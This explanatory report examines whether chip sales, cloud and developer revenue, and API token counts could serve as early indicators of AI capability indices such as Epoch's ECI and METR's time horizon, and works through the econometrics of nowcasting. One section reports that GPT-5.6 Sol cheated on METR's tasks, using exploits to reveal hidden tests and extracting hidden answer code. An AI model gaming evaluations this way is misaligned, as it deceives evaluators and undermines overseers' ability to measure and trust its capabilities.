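# Compute Sales and API Usage as Proxies for AI Capability Progress, and Whether They Survive Gaming

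## The quantity to be estimated and the indicators at hand

A nowcast is an estimate of the present value of something that will be officially or directly measured later. For example, statistical offices publish gross domestic product once a quarter and with a delay, so central banks estimate the current quarter from monthly figures such as industrial output and retail sales. The target is the quantity the nowcaster wants to know. A proxy, or indicator, is a series that arrives sooner or more often than the target and that the nowcaster uses to infer it.

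The same approach could in principle estimate the capability of the best available AI models, using commercial records as proxies: sales of the chips that train and run the models, the revenue of the cloud companies that rent out those chips, the revenue of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and traffic through their APIs. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send work to a model. Customers pay for this work, which developers measure in tokens, the small pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.

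Tracking AI progress requires something faster than testing. Evaluators usually start when a model comes out, and they can only test what they have tasks for. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the field, showing that GPT-4 stayed on top of Epoch's index for about a year. After February 2024, however, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. By the time a month-long evaluation is finished, a leading model is likely to be more than halfway through its time in front.

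Evaluators can sometimes measure a model's capabilities directly before its release, but this depends on the developer's consent. METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before the release date in Epoch's records. It could do so because OpenAI gave it access under a non-disclosure agreement, which required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

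### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most benchmarks have short useful lives. At first every model fails; a year or two later the best models get nearly everything right, and the benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and rests on a single equation:

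score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 2, the equation predicts scores of about 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

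Nobody observes capability or difficulty directly. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method works despite the gaps because some models have results on both an old benchmark and a new one, which links the two. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, so under their rule a new model needs results on at least four before it can be given a capability estimate.

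The fit uses no data on computing power and no dates. This helps when comparing the index with chip sales, because an index that included computing power would follow chip sales partly by construction.

The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 143 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that generate long working before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A trend line starting in April 2024 gives a rise closer to 15 points a year. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports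 a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. Newer models have since overtaken it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places two of them at the top.

Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's index score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range that the frontier, rising 14 points a year, takes about five and a half months to cover. Scores also change after publication, because each new result changes the whole fit. In an edition with data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. A later edition reversed their order, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new fitting method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparison between models.

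The error bars limit how useful a nowcast of the ECI could be. The frontier rises about 3.5 points per quarter, roughly half the width of that interval, so an indicator that placed the frontier to within a month's progress would be more precise than the index used to check it. Looking for changes in the pace of progress is more promising. Epoch dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024 and published that finding in December 2025, some twenty months later. The acceleration may have been detectable sooner from the benchmark data alone, but there is clearly room for a faster signal.

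The ECI also treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is not, but defend the simplification by its results. It works fairly well on average, since the equation accounts for about 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But it fails to capture some differences that matter to a buyer. In Jaeho Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Hong also tried six models, including the two that lead the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A nowcast of the ECI is an estimate of benchmark performance, even if readers want to use it as a measure of something else.

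### METR's time horizon

METR's measure, a model's time horizon, is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, records how consistently it finishes each, and works out the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon does not have to run for 12 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

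These figures have grown rapidly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for that last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. The method needs some tasks that the model cannot do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set, so the upper end of the estimate is poorly constrained.

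GPT-5.6 Sol added a different sort of trouble. METR counts as cheating any attempt in which a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of this than for any other public model it had run on the same software, and the result depends on what one does with those attempts:

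| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts, though seemingly neutral, leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which raises the upper limit to 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time human work. METR regards none of the three results as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from the scoring rule. Ho and colleagues derive a doubling time of four to five months for time horizons, and at that rate a 24-fold increase takes between a year and a half and two years.

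METR still had to assess GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This is effectively a nowcast, since it corrects a trend with other available evidence. The model's ECI score of 161, a little below Claude Fable 5's, is consistent with this conclusion.

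The two targets agree fairly well over longer stretches. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation (R²). The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, very close to METR's 3 hours. The ECI is the more workable target, though, because it has a value for most notable models and its errors are tolerable.

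### From chips to revenue

The indicators measure different stages of one causal chain. A chip maker sells processors, and a cloud company or developer installs them in a data centre. A developer trains a model on some of them and releases it. Customers then use the model through the API, and their payments are recorded as revenue. Compute sales are therefore an input recorded before the capability exists, while API usage and revenue are outcomes recorded afterwards.

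To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of dated findings, reports that world capacity was doubling every seven months as of January 2026. This total only loosely tracks the capability of the best model. One reason is delay, since a very large data centre can take up to two years to build. Another is who holds the chips. Five large cloud and internet companies owned over two-thirds of world AI compute in April 2026, and in May 2026 the leading AI developers still did not use most of the world total. The location of the chips is also uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

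The link between compute and capability weakens further inside the developers. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, and final training runs take a minority of research spending at the companies for which Epoch AI has evidence. Training compute can also rank models in the wrong order, because a developer can build a more capable model with less of it. By Epoch's account, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on later stages of training on a smaller model, yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 about 138.

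The outcome series begin on release day, which can still be earlier than a full evaluation. They exclude models that a developer has finished but not released, and they respond to much besides quality. By Epoch AI's figures, use of Claude rose by over 40% in the spring of 2026 amid a burst of public attention. When chips run short, a count of tokens served also partly measures how many chips the developer has, which is an input rather than an outcome. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of chips to generate them.

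Revenue also feeds back to the start of the chain. Compute makes up most of what AI companies spend, so higher revenue this year pays for more chips next year. Chip sales, token counts and revenue have all grown fast together, but because they partly cause one another, they provide less information than three independent indicators would.

### The indicators compared

The table lists the main series alongside the two targets. The delays shown are typical. A router is a company that passes customers' requests on to models from many developers, and a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

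| Series | Frequency | Publication delay | Coverage | Who controls the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales | Quarterly | About a month after the quarter ends | All chips the firm sells, for training and for use | The chip maker |
| Chip stock in H100-equivalents | Irregular | Months | Main chip types; smuggled chips only as a rough estimate | Outside analysts, from company disclosures |
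| Cloud revenue and capital spending | Quarterly | Three to five weeks | The whole cloud business, AI and the rest | The cloud company |
| Data-centre construction | Irregular | Weeks to months | Large sites | Outside analysts, from satellite images and permits |
| Developers' own token totals | When the developer chooses | Varies | One developer, often with several products mixed | The developer |
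| Router token counts | Daily | About a day | Customers of that router | The router company |
| Samples of chatbot use | Irregular | Weeks to months | Users in the sample | Outside researchers |
| Developers' revenue | Irregular, often as a run rate | Days to months | The whole firm, subscriptions and API together | The developer, or unnamed sources |
| ECI (target) | With new models | Days to weeks after release | Benchmark tasks | Epoch AI, partly from others' test results |
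| Time horizon (target) | Irregular | From before release to months after | Mostly software tasks | METR, with access from the developer |

Indicators that are updated more often tend to cover less of the market. Daily router counts leave out every customer who buys directly from a developer, while chip makers' accounts cover nearly everything they sell but reveal little about how it is used. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces a new source, a ChatGPT usage explorer that Epoch built on metadata from 8.3 million messages. It provides usage data that the developer does not publish itself. For many of the other indicators, the firm that publishes the number has an interest in how it looks.

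Searches in 2026 found no published model that nowcasts a capability index from chip sales, API traffic or developers' revenue. The available evidence covers separate links in the chain between these indicators and capability, such as how capability has followed training compute or how customers move when a better model appears. A case for the whole chain has to combine those studies, which cover different periods and models and sometimes define capability differently.

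## How a nowcast is estimated

Central banks estimate the current quarter's GDP with three standard methods: bridge equations, mixed-data sampling and dynamic factor models. A nowcast of AI capability would probably use one of them. All three must handle data series with different frequencies and end dates.

### Bridge equations and mixed-data sampling

A bridge equation is an ordinary regression between two quarterly series. In its simplest form, Schumacher (2014), in *MIDAS and bridge equations*, writes it roughly as follows:

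y_t = β0 + λ·y_(t−1) + β·x_t + ε_t

Here y_t is GDP growth in quarter t, y_(t−1) is growth in the previous quarter, x_t is the quarterly value of an indicator such as industrial output, and ε_t is the part of growth the equation doesn't explain. The forecaster estimates β0, λ and β by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors over past quarters.

In the middle of a quarter, the indicator has only one or two of its three months, so the forecaster predicts the missing months, usually from the indicator's recent past, combines all three into a quarterly figure and puts that into the equation. To combine monthly growth rates, the forecaster uses weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 over five months, because a quarter's average level depends partly on growth late in the previous quarter. In an AI version, y_t could be the rise in the ECI and x_t the growth in tokens sent through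 a router. At the start of November, the forecaster would have October's token count and would have to predict November's and December's.

Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, avoids the guess. Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004), in *The MIDAS Touch*, introduced regressions that relate a slow series directly to the recent values of a faster one. For the next quarter's growth, the equation is:

y_(t+1) = β0 + λ·y_t + β1·(b_0·x_0 + b_1·x_1 + … + b_K·x_K) + ε_(t+1)

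In this equation x_0 is the latest monthly value of the indicator, x_1 the value a month earlier, and so on back to x_K. The lag weights b_0 to b_K add up to one, so β1 measures the indicator's overall effect. Estimating each weight separately soon becomes hopeless. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, give the example of a monthly target that depends on six months of daily data, which would need 132 weights. They make the weights follow a curve instead, such as the exponential Almon lag:

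b_k = exp(θ1·k + θ2·k²) / Σ_j exp(θ1·j + θ2·j²)

This curve has only two unknowns, θ1 and θ2. With three months of data, θ1 = −1 and θ2 = 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while setting both to zero gives equal weights. The estimated curve also determines how much past data the regression effectively uses, since the weights can fall to almost zero. Estimation takes some extra computation because least squares no longer has a direct solution. Each forecast horizon also needs a separate equation.

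Schumacher compared the two methods on euro-area GDP, using a large set of monthly indicators, and found that neither was clearly better. Their ranking changed with the indicator and the years tested, especially around the financial crisis. Averaging the nowcasts from many single-indicator equations gave steadier results than any one of them.

For AI, the choice between these methods matters less than the shortage of target data. The period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to September 2026 provides only about 14 quarterly observations. The MIDAS equation above has five unknowns (β0, λ, β1, θ1 and θ2), so an indicator can easily fit well by chance. Daily token counts don't help, because they add detail about the indicator but no more observations of capability.

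### Dynamic factor models

Central banks watch far more series than a bridge equation can hold, and the series end on different dates. In the middle of a month, this month's business survey may already be out while the latest industrial output figure still refers to last month. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, call this the "jagged edge" of the data. Their model handles it by assuming that a few hidden factors drive most of the movement in all the series:

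x_(i,t) = μ_i + λ_i·F_t + ξ_(i,t)

F_t = A·F_(t−1) + u_t

y_t = α + β·F_t + ε_t

The first line splits series i into its average μ_i, its response λ_i to the common factors F_t, and a remainder ξ_(i,t) specific to that series. The second describes how the factors change from month to month, where A sets how much of last month's value carries over and u_t represents new shocks. The last line is a bridge equation that relates the factors to GDP.

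Estimation takes two steps. The forecaster first cuts the data back to the last month for which every series has a figure and computes principal components, the weighted averages that capture as much of the series' common movement as possible. Regressions on these components give the model's coefficients. The forecaster then runs a Kalman filter over the full data, including the jagged edge. The filter carries forward an estimate and its uncertainty, and corrects both whenever a new figure arrives. Giannone and colleagues use a version called the Kalman smoother, which also corrects the estimates for earlier months. Where a figure is missing, they set its error variance to infinity, so it gets no weight.

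A new data release changes the nowcast only if it differs from what the model predicted. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) calls this difference the "news" and shows that each revision to the nowcast is a weighted sum of these differences. For example, if the model predicted that OpenAI's revenue would double, a report that it has doubled doesn't change the nowcast.

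Giannone and colleagues applied the model to about 200 US series and tracked how much each batch of releases improved the nowcast. The batch with the largest effect contained the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's business survey, the first release to cover the current month. Industrial output measures production more directly, but it arrived too late to add anything. For AI, this is a reason to prefer daily router counts to chip makers' quarterly accounts, even if the accounts are more closely related to capability. But speed alone isn't enough. When Bańbura and colleagues added daily financial data to a model of US GDP, the nowcast did not become more precise.

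A dynamic factor model needs many series, each with a long history. The US series began in 1982, so the model had 13 years of monthly figures before its first test nowcast in 1995. The number of series matters because the remainders ξ average out only across a large number of them. AI has perhaps ten usable series, and their remainders are unlikely to be independent, because revenue pays for chips and chips limit how many tokens a developer can serve.

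Consumer spending is a component of GDP, and industrial output measures part of the production that GDP counts, but chip sales and subscriptions are not parts of AI capability. The common factor in AI's commercial series might well be demand for AI services, and the forecaster would need separate evidence to connect that demand to capability.

A more realistic model for AI would have one hidden variable, the capability of the best AI system, and a few indicators. The Kalman filter works the same way on this smaller model.

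### One update worked through

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let C_t be the capability of the best available model in month t, on the ECI scale. The model assumes steady progress plus a random part, and an indicator that gives a noisy reading z_t:

C_t = C_(t−1) + d + u_t

z_t = C_t + e_t

The drift d is the expected progress per month, and the error e_t has variance R. Before the indicator arrives, the forecaster has a prior estimate m with variance P. The update is then:

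gain K = P / (P + R)

nowcast = m + K·(z − m)

new variance = (1 − K)·P

Suppose the last ECI reading, three months ago, was 162, and the drift is 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year. The prior estimate is 162 + 3 × 1.25 = 165.75. Suppose its variance is 4, which is a standard deviation of 2 points. Developers' revenue is then reported above trend, and past experience suggests that revenue at this level corresponds to an index of 169.75, with an error variance of 16.

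The gain is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. The reading is 4 points above the prior, so the nowcast rises by a fifth of that, to 166.55. The new variance is (1 − 0.2) × 4 = 3.2, so the standard deviation falls only from 2.0 to 1.79.

The improvement is small because information adds up as the inverse of the variance. The prior contributes 1/4 = 0.25 and the indicator 1/16 = 0.0625, for a total of 0.3125, which is 1/3.2. An indicator with twice the typical error of the prior therefore has only a quarter of its weight. To halve the standard deviation to 1 point, the forecaster would need twelve such indicators with independent errors. The table shows the same reading of 169.75 with different error variances:

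| Error variance of the indicator | Gain | Nowcast | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 167.75 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 166.55 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 165.99 | 1.94 |
| Infinite (no figure yet) | 0 | 165.75 | 2.00 |

Adding a second indicator helps less if the two indicators' errors are correlated. Two indicators with variance 16 and independent errors would reduce the nowcast's variance to 2.67. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might when the same surge in demand raises both revenue and token counts, the variance falls only to 3.

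The error variance is hard to estimate in practice because revenue isn't measured in ECI points. If revenue growth g follows g = a + b·C + v, the implied reading of C is (g − a)/b, and its error variance is the variance of v divided by b². Halving b therefore quadruples the error variance. The forecaster also has to estimate b from the same 14 quarters. The calculation assumes that firms report their figures honestly, and choosing the gain when a firm may be inflating them is a separate problem.

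The prior variance of 4 is, if anything, too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Measurement error in the last reading would then account for the whole variance of 4, with nothing left for uncertainty about three months of progress. With a prior variance of 6, the gain rises to 0.27. Because the prior variance grows with the time since the last good test, indicators become more useful as that time passes.

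### Shared trends and spurious regression

The ECI has risen by roughly the same number of points each year, and chip capacity, token counts and revenue have all grown roughly exponentially. The logarithm of an exponential series is a straight line, so the logarithm of any of these will correlate strongly with the ECI, as would the logarithm of a savings account balance with fixed interest. A regression of the ECI on the logarithm of that balance would fit about as well as a straight line through time, because the balance changes only with the date.

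Economists call this problem spurious regression. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) pointed to many published regressions that combined a very good fit (a high R²) with an extremely low Durbin–Watson statistic. That statistic is the sum of squared changes in the error from one period to the next, divided by the sum of squared errors. It is near 2 when errors are unrelated over time and near 0 when they drift slowly. Slow drift is a sign that the equation has left out something persistent.

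Granger and Newbold also simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which every random step is permanent. The standard test should find a false relation between them 5% of the time, but it did so 76% of the time, according to a textbook chapter from Reed College. The error rate rises with more data, but regressing the changes in one series on the changes in the other brings it back to normal.

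The useful evidence about an AI indicator is therefore in its deviations from trend. The forecaster has to check whether the ECI rose unusually fast during, shortly before or shortly after the quarters when revenue grew unusually fast. This removes most of the apparent correlation and leaves small movements that measurement error can easily hide. The ECI rises about 3.5 points in a typical quarter, and the standard deviation of a single score is about 2. Subtracting a fitted straight line instead is unsafe if the series are random walks, because the residuals still wander and can produce false relationships.

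Two series that each wander can still move together in the long run. Economists call them cointegrated if some combination of them, such as C_t − β·x_t, keeps returning to a stable level. A cointegration test regresses one series on the other and checks whether the errors keep returning to zero. If they do, the relation between the levels of the two series is meaningful and the forecaster can use it.

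With so little data, such a test would probably fail to detect a real relation. Suppose 80% of any gap between the ECI and the level implied by revenue remains after one quarter. The test has to distinguish 0.8 from 1, the value if gaps never closed. With 14 quarters, the standard error is roughly 0.16, so 0.8 is only 1.25 standard errors below 1, and the usual test requires more than three. By this rough calculation, establishing the relation would take about 25 years of data. Monthly data over the same period would give the same 1.25, because the gap closes less in each month.

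### A target that moves in jumps

The capability of the best available model is a running maximum, so it stays flat until a better model comes out and never falls. When Epoch AI studied the trend in its index from December 2021 to December 2025, it had scores for 149 models, only 17 of which had set a new record at release. Even with the releases since then, the frontier has at most a few dozen steps.

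Because of these steps, a forecast's accuracy can depend on which date the forecaster chooses for the comparison. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on August 7, 2025. By November 17 the frontier had risen only to 150.3, while a trend forecast of 15 points a year would have put it at 154.2, almost 4 points too high. The next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0, making the same forecast nearly right. It is therefore better to fix the comparison dates in advance or to use a smoothed frontier as the target.

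Taking the maximum of noisy scores also biases the index upward. If three models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be 1.7 points too high on average. At 15 points a year, that is about six weeks of progress. The bias is larger when more developers are close to the frontier, so the index can rise a little just because competition has increased.

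The early scores are even more uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, whereas the interval for GPT-5.1 covers only about 3 points. A regression that treats all scores as equally reliable gives the weakest data too much influence. The scores also keep changing as new results arrive. When Epoch added older models for its trend study, the rankings barely moved; the largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd place. But a quarterly rise is the difference between two scores, so a one-point revision to either is large compared with a typical rise of 3.5 points.

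The indicators change after publication too. A company can restate its revenue or reclassify part of its cloud business, and analysts revise their estimates of the chip stock. So a model fitted to today's figures uses information that nobody had at the time.

### Break tests and drifting coefficients

Even a sound relation may not last. A structural break is a lasting change in the relation between proxy and target, and the classic tool for finding one is the Chow test. The forecaster splits the data at a chosen date, fits the equation to each part and checks how much the fit improves over a single equation:

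F = [(S − S1 − S2)/k] / [(S1 + S2)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors for the single equation, S1 and S2 are the sums for the two parts, k is the number of coefficients, and n is the number of observations. A large F means that the two parts differ. With 14 quarters and two coefficients, n − 2k is only 10.

The Chow test requires the forecaster to choose the break date beforehand. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for unknown dates and for several breaks at once. It searches all permitted dates for the ones with the smallest total error, then applies stricter thresholds, because the best of many candidates will look good by chance. Each segment must contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%. With 14 quarters, that is about two observations, which a straight line always fits perfectly.

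Epoch AI ran a related test for a change in the ECI's trend, using the index's short record and no commercial indicator. It tried 5,000 candidate dates for the break and looked for the best-fitting pair of straight lines that meet there. The best date was April 8, 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients, improved from 48.8 to 43.6 (lower is better).

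These figures imply that the break reduced the sum of squared errors by about 42%. If Epoch had fixed the date in advance, the F-statistic would be about 10, well above the usual threshold of 4.6. But searching over dates more than doubles the threshold in large samples, so the result is borderline. Epoch's resampling gave similarly borderline support, with the two-line model scoring better in about 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The 90% intervals are March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the increase in speed. Epoch did not compare the break with a smooth acceleration, so a gradual change may fit the data just as well.

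The uncertainty matters because the nowcast's drift comes from this trend. A forecaster who kept using 8.3 points a year after the change to 15.5 would estimate about 7 points too low after a year. Ho and colleagues tested how soon such a change could be detected in benchmark data. In simulations with moderate noise, where all new models improved faster, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the 38% rate, an alarm would raise a 10% chance that progress had doubled in speed to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling.

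On the actual record, the method estimated that the slope had risen by a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so it would not have flagged the 2024 acceleration. They describe the method as ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, which handles data that arrive one point at a time, could provide better ones. Commercial indicators could also help if they reacted to a change of pace before the benchmarks did.

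Another approach is to let the relation change a little every quarter:

β_t = β_(t−1) + η_t

The Kalman filter can track this drifting coefficient the same way it tracks capability. The forecaster has to choose how much β can drift by setting the ratio of the variance of η to the variance of the noise in the data. Suppose for simplicity that the indicator stays at a constant level. If the ratio is 0.01, each new observation corrects about a tenth of the error in the estimate of β, and after a sudden break the estimate takes about seven quarters to register half the change. If the ratio is 1, the estimate moves 62% of the way in a single quarter, but it also follows random noise. Fourteen quarters of data are hardly enough to tell which ratio is right, so the result depends mostly on the forecaster's assumption.

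### How to judge a nowcast

A fair test of a nowcasting model uses only the figures that were available at the time. For each past date, the forecaster estimates the model on the data published by then, makes a nowcast and compares it with the target. Fitting the whole history at once and reporting a high R² shows little, because the model is being tested on the same data used to fit it. A model that does well at first can also fail later. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, was promising early on but became badly inaccurate.

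Even Giannone and colleagues could not run this test in full. Each of their nowcasts used only the series available at that point in the month, but the values came from a dataset collected in March 2005 and included later revisions. They call this a "pseudo" real-time test. A proper test for AI would need saved copies of each edition of the ECI, the router counts as they stood each day, and revenue figures as first reported. It would also have to specify which edition of the index the nowcasts are judged against.

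Giannone and colleagues compared their nowcast with a simple forecast that GDP would grow at a constant rate. From 1995 to 2004, their model's mean squared error was 91% of the simple forecast's for the current quarter and 105% for the next quarter, and it stayed above 100% at longer horizons. Professional forecasters did about as well as the model for the current quarter, at 94%. Even within the current quarter, the model was less accurate than the simple forecast until the second month's employment report came in. Bańbura and colleagues report that, across the wider literature, nowcasts improve substantially on simple forecasts only at very short horizons.

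In AI, the simple alternative is to assume that the ECI keeps rising at its recent pace, and that forecast is hard to beat. Starting from Claude Fable 5's score of 162 in June 2026, a rise of 1.25 points a month gives 165.75 for September, when GPT-6 Astra came out and scored 166. An indicator has to improve on an error of about 0.25 points or signal that the trend is about to change.

Proving an improvement would also take a long time. Suppose the worked example is right and the indicator reduces the error variance from 4 to 3.2. Over 14 quarters, the expected gain in accuracy would be smaller than its sampling error. A forecaster who scored one nowcast each quarter would need around 72 quarters, or 18 years, before the gain reached two standard errors. Comparing several developers, each with its own revenue and best model, would provide more observations, but developers that face the same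 chip shortages and surges in demand are not independent cases.

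## Chip and cloud sales, and how closely capability has followed compute

### From revenue to computing power

Nvidia reports its sales in dollars, but a nowcast of capability needs a measure of computing power. Epoch AI makes the conversion for each of the main chip makers, and the steps are clearest for Nvidia, the largest. Nvidia's data-centre division took in $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch first subtracts networking (the cables and switches that connect chips), which leaves $102.3 billion. It then subtracts software and cloud services, which make up a few per cent of that. Epoch splits the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter, and divides each model's share by an estimated price to get a number of chips.

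Finally, they weight each chip by its performance, measured as peak 8-bit operations per second relative to an H100. For example, in Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2025, spending of about $23.3 billion on Nvidia's B300, at $43,000 a chip, comes to 541,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total is 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million. An H20, which Nvidia cut down to satisfy US export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

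The chip price is the weakest part of this calculation. Press and analyst figures for a single H100 have ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000, and some of the revenue pays for complete servers rather than chips alone. But Nvidia's own shipment numbers provide a good check on the result. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total, weighted by chip performance, is about 7% too low, a fairly small error for a method that depends on press reports of prices.

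Sales are harder to estimate for the other chip makers. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't publish volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and an estimated production cost per chip. AMD reports its AI chip sales together with those of ordinary server processors. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch has the least confidence in that estimate. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two.

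A forecaster mainly needs growth rates, which a constant error in the assumed price doesn't affect. If the assumed H100 price is 10% too high in every quarter, the estimated number of chips is too low by a constant proportion, and estimated growth is still correct. Changes in the mix of products do distort growth estimates. At $25,000 each, $10 billion buys 400,000 H100s. The same sum spent on Nvidia's B200 at $37,000 buys 270,000 chips, which count as about 680,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is even wider for custom chips. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025 bought almost six times the computing performance of a dollar spent on H100s, in part because Google pays its supplier's price and not Nvidia's. A forecaster who uses chip makers' revenue without converting it to H100-equivalents will therefore miss a lot of the growth in compute.

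### The resulting series

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It was released on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Its Nvidia data ended in October 2025, and a later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. This is the growth of new capacity added each quarter, not of the total stock. The two grow at the same rate only if growth is steady, and it has not been. In an October 29, 2026 update, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived just after ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5 times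 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

Single quarters are noisy. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *AI chips*, estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips.

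Peak 8-bit operations are also a questionable unit, because they measure only a chip's rated maximum speed. Running a model for users (inference) depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data as well. In another finding on the same list, Jason Li estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long, many-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The two series would give a forecaster quite different estimates of how much AI work the world's chips can do.

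### Faster signals

Chip makers report quarterly, but some related data arrives sooner. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, publishes its revenue every month, about ten days after the month ends. This is an early signal because TSMC has to make the silicon before Nvidia can sell a finished product. But the total also includes processors for phones and personal computers, and TSMC reports it in Taiwan dollars, so exchange-rate changes can look like changes in demand.

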